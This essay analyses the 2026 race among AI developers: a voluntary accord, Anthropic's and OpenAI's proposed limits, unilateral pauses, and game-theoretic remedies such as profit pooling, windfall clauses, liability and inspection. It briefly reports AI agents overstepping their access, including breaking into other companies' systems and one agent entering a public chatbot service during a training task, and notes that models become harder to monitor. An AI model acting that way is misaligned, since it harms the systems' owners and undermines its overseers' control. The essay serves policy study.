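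The accord is a weak restraint. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no legal duties or penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply while one tested its models much less thoroughly. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI either, which is why Gan expects it not to slow the race.

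The people who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about what should follow. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026) quotes both remarks in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and reports that OpenAI launched a range of products the same day that were meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Signing the accord had not required it to postpone the launch or the fundraising.

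### What Anthropic told investors

Four weeks later Anthropic filed its prospectus. A prospectus is better evidence of a company's plans than an essay by its chief executive, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

Mowshowitz concludes from the document that Anthropic would host the evaluators but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. He also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan was to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, because it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. In September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued very carefully, "if at all".

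The essay and the prospectus are easier to reconcile if the danger Anthropic describes to investors is that of falling behind by giving up automated research while its rivals continue. If a common limit stopped all developers, none would lose its place. Anthropic could therefore plan to automate its research and sincerely want a rule against going too far with it. But until such a rule exists, the business plan leads towards the outcome Amodei warned about, and investors have funded that plan.

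David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. He called this a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk.

### A limit measured by perplexity

Developers that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

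A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how uncertain the model is. A perplexity of 2 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and if it uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, its figures convert like this:

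| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The steps look small, but Pachocki argues each brought abilities nobody had predicted. These abilities came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later stages mostly draw out abilities the model already has. He thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring probably won't advance as quickly.

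He therefore proposed a first common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI better, for instance with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman widened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers passed each one.

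Neither text commits OpenAI to stopping at a specific point. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he also left open which safety milestone would lift the limit and who would verify that it had been met. Altman called the later proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

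OpenAI gave something up by publishing its scores, since rivals can use them to judge how its pretraining is going. But outsiders can't check the scores, because the main test data is OpenAI's internal code, and a rival can hardly run its models on that. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying the news site TechCrunch, makes the same point about verification. Developers would need a shared set of test data, preferably one that an outside body kept secret so that nobody could train for it.

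Perplexity also doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

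A limit on perplexity might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Progress in reinforcement learning would then speed up while progress on perplexity slowed.

Any measure used to limit development would help some developers more than others. A limit on perplexity would restrain whoever was ahead in pretraining while letting others catch up to the limit. It would also suit a company that was especially good at reinforcement learning, because that work could continue. OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 through reinforcement learning, but its recent gains have come largely from pretraining, so it isn't clear that the limit would favour OpenAI.

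According to El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle*, Anthropic had published three measures of its own in September to show how fast AI was advancing as models took over more of their own development. A limit on automated research would most restrict companies that rely on it heavily and would help those with enough researchers and chips to do without it. If Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus is right, Anthropic would be among the companies restricted. So neither company's proposal is clearly a trick to hold back the other, though both companies know far more than outsiders about which limit they would reach first.

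### What two developers did alone

Both companies also reported slowing down without an agreement. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

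These delays contradict the strongest form of the argument that no developer can slow down alone, but only slightly. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the length or cost of its pause. InfoCom reports that the pause followed a series of accidents, including one in which an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task. A company with no interest in cooperation might also pause to fix a fault like that. Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to any accident, which makes it somewhat better evidence of voluntary restraint. But six weeks is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted, and neither company promised to slow down again.

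Amodei called for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and more general pacing of the most advanced AI. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken some first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

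### China and President Trump

The main objection to an American slowdown is that China would not join it. Open models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Yeni Şafak. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones continued at full speed, the Chinese would catch up in about four months. If the Americans went at half speed, the Chinese would take about eight months to catch up, and the Americans would make four months of progress in that time. Either way, the Americans would gain only about four months for safety work before losing their lead, less than the one or two years Amodei wanted.

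That arithmetic may be too pessimistic. American developers have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer. Chinese developers also learn from American models by distilling them and would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and by preventing distillation and theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. These measures might give American developers more time, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

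Amodei described several possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, have models tested before release, or set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on verification, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

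Trump's opposition is a more immediate obstacle. On the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" AI, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A private agreement to slow down could break competition law, and the safest way to make one binding is for the government to require it, but Trump would have to sign such a law and he prefers voluntary promises. His opposition also doesn't hurt the developers' leaders if they want credit for proposing a limit on development that they don't expect to face.

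### Why developers called for restraint

Sincere alarm plausibly explains the calls. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, models were speeding up research, and many of the people who knew most about both had signed the July statement. OpenAI's leaders, however, may have become alarmed only when the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that they had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier.

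Others suspected that the warning was marketing, because saying a product could take over the internet also advertises how powerful it is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's essay appeared while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that the concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei should not be trusted with so much power over the pace of development.

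Apart from the suspicious timing, the evidence fits poorly with the idea that the calls for slower development were marketing. If Anthropic had wanted to use the danger of AI to impress investors, it would have stressed that danger in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Amodei also asked for a legal limit on the speed of development eleven days after the shares began trading, too late to help the offering. Altman backed restraint after ruling out a listing that year, although OpenAI still had to raise money privately.

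A slowdown could also protect the leading developers' profits. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research, so if every developer did less research, each could save money or serve more customers. New models would stay competitive for longer, and prices might fall more slowly. But a limit on only the most capable models would let cheaper rivals catch up. Moonshot already sells its best model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A rule would protect the leaders' profits only if it also held back these rivals or imposed costs that the rivals couldn't afford.

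The developers have acted most like companies that want a common rule out of self-interest. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any developer could lead to public anger and sweeping regulation affecting all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company in that position gains if everyone is more careful and loses if it alone is slow. It would accept evaluators and short delays on its own and ask for a shared limit on speed, as Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly done. However, a company that feared AI but distrusted its rivals would do much the same.

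A limit that hurt its sponsor would help to show whether the sponsor was motivated by fear of the danger or by profit. If a developer's next model would be the first to reach a proposed threshold, the developer would have to wait while its rivals caught up. A company interested mainly in profit would want the threshold moved unless it thought the danger was very large, whereas one that feared the danger would have more reason to accept it. If the leading developers supported laws requiring expensive audits for everyone but resisted limits on their own best models, protecting their profits would become the more likely explanation.

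It would also help to know how a developer uses the time it gains. Amodei wants to spend it on alignment. A company that slows its training and moves the spare chips to safety research is spending money on caution, but if it uses them to serve more customers, the slowdown may be increasing its profits. Evaluators with employee-like access could find out how the chips are used, and could tell the public if their contracts allowed it.

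## Ways to reduce the pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily slowed down a little and want a rule that would make everyone slow down. Until such a rule exists, governments and developers could weaken the incentive to race. Researchers have worked out several ways to do this, but few have got far in practice, and some would work only if companies cared about things their investors don't.

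### Sharing the prize with rivals

In the two-developer game, a prize of 60 makes both developers go fast. Each then expects 4, although each would expect 30 if both stayed safe. Suppose they agree in advance that the winner will pay a fraction s of the prize into a pool, which they will split equally. The agreement changes the reward for going fast alone:

1. Unless there is a catastrophe, the fast developer gets half the pool, 30s, whoever wins.
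2. It also has an 80% chance of winning the rest of the prize, 60(1 − s). Together these are worth 30s + 48(1 − s), or 48 − 18s.
3. It has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 10% chance of losing its existing business, worth 100. It therefore expects 0.9 × (48 − 18s) − 10, or 33.2 − 16.2s.
4. Staying safe alongside a safe rival is still worth 30. Going fast stops paying when 33.2 − 16.2s is less than 30, which happens once s exceeds 3.2/16.2, or about 20%.

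The threshold is the same when the rival goes fast. Going fast is then worth 4 regardless of how much the developers pool, while staying safe is worth 0.8 + 16.2s.

If the developers pool 20% of the prize, the winner keeps 90% of it and the loser gets 10%. Neither loses anything on average, since each still expects 30 if both are safe. But so little sharing is enough only because both have valuable businesses to protect. If they had nothing to lose but the prize, they would have to pool about 81% of it.

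The example leaves out any developer that stays outside the pool and competes for a whole prize. It also assumes that the winner pays, although a company that controlled AGI might be hard to sue. A developer that races because it distrusts its rival's values would not slow down for a tenth of the money. Pooling would also probably be illegal without special legal protection. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned an agreement between two Tucson newspapers to pool their profits, partly because it weakened their incentive to compete. Developers would be pooling the prize in order to weaken that incentive.

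Developers could also share the gains from AGI by owning stakes in each other, but the existing stakes mostly run one way. Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, owns 27% of OpenAI, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. OpenAI doesn't own a comparable share of Microsoft, so it has less reason to accept losing to Microsoft than Microsoft has to accept losing to OpenAI. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are similarly one-sided.

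*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, under a framework set by government. Countries without a leading developer would then have something to gain from another country's success. A commenter on the paper objects that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, who the commenter believes have made the world more dangerous. Wide shareholding would also do little to reduce the pressure on the developers themselves unless they held each other's shares.

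### Giving the prize to the public

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause, from O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*. A company signs a binding promise, long before it has any prospect of extreme profits, to give away part of them if they ever arrive. Its share rises with its profits as a proportion of world output. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, the proposed rates work out like this:

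| Part of a company's annual profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | Nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion (1%) | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion (10%) | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality, and they wanted the promise to be cheap to make. They calculate that for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the promise would cost about $650 million in present value. They argue that directors could lawfully agree to this, just as a young company can grant its founder share options that may become worth billions.

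The clause could also make a race safer, depending on how much developers value the money they give away. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model in *Racing to the precipice*. In one case, all the companies know each other's capabilities, and the race carries a 60% risk of disaster without the clause. If the companies pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, whichever of them donates it, the risk falls to 36%. Losing is then less bad for a company, because the winner's donations go to causes it also values. If the companies place no value on donated money, the risk stays at 60%. The pledge then halves both what a company gains by winning and what it would lose in a disaster, so the balance between speed and safety doesn't change.

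The result is more hopeful in the two-developer game because a catastrophe in that game also destroys the developers' existing businesses. If the winner gives away a quarter of the prize, V falls from 60 to 45, just below the level at which a developer gains by going fast. Each developer then expects 22.5, less than the 30 it would expect with a pool but much more than the 4 it gets in a race.

At the proposed rates, however, a company would give away a quarter of its profits only if they exceeded about $15 trillion a year. A company with $1 trillion in profits would give away $8.8 billion, or less than 1%. Developers competing for less than a large share of the world economy would therefore notice little difference.

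Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that nobody gives up money alone. They find that companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. But the scheme requires companies to value donations quite highly. In their typical case, companies would pledge the whole prize only if a donated dollar was worth at least 60 cents to them. A founder might value donations that much, but most shareholders probably wouldn't.

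No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, but OpenAI has dropped it. The OpenAI Foundation's stake still gives the public a share of the company's success, but it gives rivals nothing, and OpenAI's other shareholders still gain more the more completely the company beats its rivals.

### The promise to help a safer rival

In its Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

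The promise was still in OpenAI's Charter in June 2026, after the company's conversion in October 2025. Altman's principles of April 2026 don't repeat it, and the most cooperation they propose is working with other AGI efforts when serious safety problems arise. OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the condition, and it continues to compete with all its rivals.

Somebody could argue that Anthropic met the condition in 2026, since it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and its chief executive thought AI had begun to build its own successors. But OpenAI had models of similar ability, so it could reasonably deny that Anthropic would build AGI first. It could also deny that Anthropic was careful enough. The Charter names no outside judge, and a developer in a close race can nearly always believe it still has a chance.

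In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. If rivals trusted this promise, it would reward them for being careful as well as fast, because only a careful leader would get OpenAI's help. It would also remove the most dangerous part of the race, when a developer slightly behind the leader has the most reason to cut corners. But the Charter doesn't specify what OpenAI would receive in return. OpenAI would still have to pay for its data centres, and its investors would own a company that had stopped competing for the largest prize in its industry. A contract that gave the assisting company a fixed share of the leader's profits would be easier to keep, provided that competition law allowed it.

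### Making careless developers pay

A developer that could lose everything in a disaster would seem to have reason enough to be careful. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why that might not be so. In the model, two players race to deploy AGI. Suppose that it has an 80% chance of being safe, that deploying it costs 10, and that a disaster would cost each player 100 whoever caused it. If the winner takes a prize of V, the payoffs are:

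- Deploying first: 0.8V − 20 − 10
- Letting the rival deploy first: −20

Both options include the same expected loss of 20 from a disaster, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above 12.5, even if a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000. But a player that deploys first expects to gain overall only when V is above 37.5. Between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens this range. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5.

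Fear of a less careful rival makes the problem worse. If a player believes that its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 70%, letting the rival go first adds 10 to its expected harm. Deployment also costs 10, so in this example the player would deploy for a prize of any size. A player with this belief has more reason to go first the worse it thinks a disaster would be.

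The calculation depends on the assumption that somebody is about to deploy. If both players can wait and watch each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shared danger can lead them to hold back. Tan's result therefore applies best to the end of a race, when each player thinks its rival is ready.

Tan proposes an extra penalty for a player that deploys an unsafe AGI. Because only that player bears the penalty, it doesn't cancel out as the shared loss does. A penalty of 200, twice each player's loss from the disaster, makes players wait until V reaches 62.5, when deployment is worth its risk to the two of them combined. A penalty of 50 makes them wait until V reaches 25, compared with 12.5 without a penalty. Giving the loser a share of the prize can have the same effect as the 200 penalty, but the share would have to be 40%, far more than the 10% in the two-developer game, because in Tan's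 model a player that holds back doesn't make the world any safer.

Nobody could collect such a penalty after a disaster that destroyed the courts, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money before deployment. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. In the equations, by contrast, a player pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. The change helps the proposal because the deposit could be much smaller than Tan's formula suggests. A certain loss of 40 deters a player at least as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. But the scheme would then depend on the people who issued the certificates.

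Ordinary liability law has a similar weakness with very large harms. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to lose only $15 billion. Liability would therefore make it take into account only 15% of the expected harm.

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of the risk they create before any accident happens, because riskier behaviour would raise their premiums. Insurance can also make a company careless, since somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout thinks the good effect could outweigh the bad one if insurers inspected developers closely and refused to cover those that ignored their advice. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, through one specialised insurer that the developers might own together,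 and banning individual companies from insuring themselves.

If an accident at an American nuclear plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other plants must contribute. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. A similar arrangement would give AI developers a reason to report dangerous behaviour to each other. But nuclear technology changes slowly, while an AI insurer would have to price the risks of a model that didn't exist a few months earlier. No premium could pay for an accident that killed everyone, either. Trout doesn't expect developers and insurers to set up such a scheme unless governments require it.

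Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that liability, profit-sharing and inspection all need an authority that can force developers to comply, and no such authority exists for the whole world. Kapelko instead suggests a broker that developers would use voluntarily. It would arrange deals for developers to share computing power or data, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. Developers would pay the fee because finding and negotiating such deals themselves would cost more.

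However, these deals would also make AI arrive sooner. Kapelko's fee is meant to offset the extra danger, but this works only if the research it funds doesn't also make models more capable. Alignment research often does, since a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful product. If too much of the money went to such research, the broker would speed up the race between developers.

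### Fewer developers, or better-funded ones

If the two developers in the game merged, they would no longer compete with each other. The merged company would get the whole prize of 60 by staying safe but would expect only 34 if one of its halves went fast, so it would stay safe however large the prize became. Real mergers would only reduce competition, because other companies and countries would still compete. But they would leave fewer developers, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra money can make AGI safer when there are fewer developers, because each firm has a good chance that its own AI will arrive first.

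The price of compute also affects safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. When compute costs more, developers buy less of it for both purposes, so whether a higher price improves safety depends on how much harder an AI system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

In the main example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them. If a 10% gain in performance makes the same safety work about 5% less effective, doubling all compute improves the odds of avoiding disaster by 19%, and a tax on compute would make AI less safe. If the same gain makes safety work about 13% less effective, doubling all compute worsens the odds by 16%, and a tax would make AI safer.

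Nobody has measured this relationship for AGI. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable, which favours a tax on training compute. But a tax in one country could drive training abroad. It would also fall on the compute that serves customers unless inspectors could distinguish it from training compute.

Subsidies are harder still to get right. Jensen and colleagues find that giving one developer cheap enough compute can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm by helping a developer compete without putting it far enough ahead to stop racing. When better performance makes safety much harder, helping the weaker developer catch up is also a mistake, because closely matched developers put less effort into safety. Subsidising a more careful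 developer helps reliably only if it is much more careful than its competitors.

This is a problem for governments, which usually offer moderate subsidies and spread them across many recipients. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have given developers investment and computing power on a far larger scale, but they have backed several rivals at once, which is close to what the model implies funders should avoid.

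Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public developer that puts safety before speed. If it won the race to AGI, its AI would probably be safer. Private companies might also slow down, because they would have less to fear from its progress than from a reckless rival's. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* says Switzerland is pursuing something similar. But Switzerland would struggle to match the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, and a public developer far behind the leaders would give them little reason to change. A larger country could afford a developer that kept up, but its government might then want to use it to beat other countries.

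The more completely any of these measures ends the race, the more power it leaves with the winner. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports Altman's warning that the results "could be extremely dystopian" if one person or company used very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone. OpenAI has since argued that commercial competition helps prevent such a concentration of power. The argument is sound, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. A single subsidised developer would have no rivals to rush it, expose its mistakes or offer its staff other jobs. Keeping two or three developers under close supervision would be less dangerous in that respect, although they would still race to some extent.

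### Rules that bind everyone

A rule that applies to all developers can reduce the pressure without changing the prize or the number of developers. In the two-developer game with a prize of 60, going fast is worth 3.2 more than staying safe, whatever the rival does. A fine of more than 3.2 for going fast would therefore lead both developers to stay safe, raising each one's expected payoff from 4 to 30.

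Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. InfoCom reports the same reasoning from OpenAI, which said it had paused its own training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. This motive is a good reason to take companies seriously when they ask for regulation.

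The safety work that Altman described in September is an example of what a rule might require. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument for why the work is safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman admitted that such steps slow development and hoped that other developers would adopt their own. He also welcomed a federal framework with the same safety requirements for everyone. A developer that writes careful safety cases falls behind rivals that write none, but a rule would delay them all by about the same amount.

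The fine for going fast has to grow with the prize. If the prize rises from 60 to 300, going fast is then worth 56 more than staying safe, and the fine must be more than 17 times as large as before. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine has to double. Commercial investment therefore makes a weak rule less effective over time unless penalties and inspections increase with it.

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with New York's requirements starting in January 2027. These rules make it riskier for a developer to quietly abandon its own policy, and they give each developer a little more evidence about the others. But neither law limits the speed of development, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic earned that much every eight minutes in the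 third quarter of 2026, and a month's delay to its growth might have cost it $2 billion.

Enforcing a limit on the speed of development would require much closer inspection than these laws provide. Cloud companies know how much compute each customer uses, and the long contracts that put developers under pressure also record how much compute each developer has. But inspectors would need access to a data centre's operations to know whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers, and access to the developer's internal information to know what the training was for.

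That kind of access is even harder to arrange between countries. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The proposal makes clever use of commercial motives, but it would help governments identify what an AI system was for without slowing anyone down, and it would give the cartel's members power over everyone outside it.

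Inspection could also become less useful as AGI approaches. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race early on, because a leader that can see that its rival is years behind knows it has time for safety work. Near the end, the rival would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and might deploy an unsafe system while it still could. Tan therefore recommends combining inspection with giving the loser a share of the prize. Developers would have to agree on that share while each still thought it might lose, since a company sure of winning would have little reason to sign.
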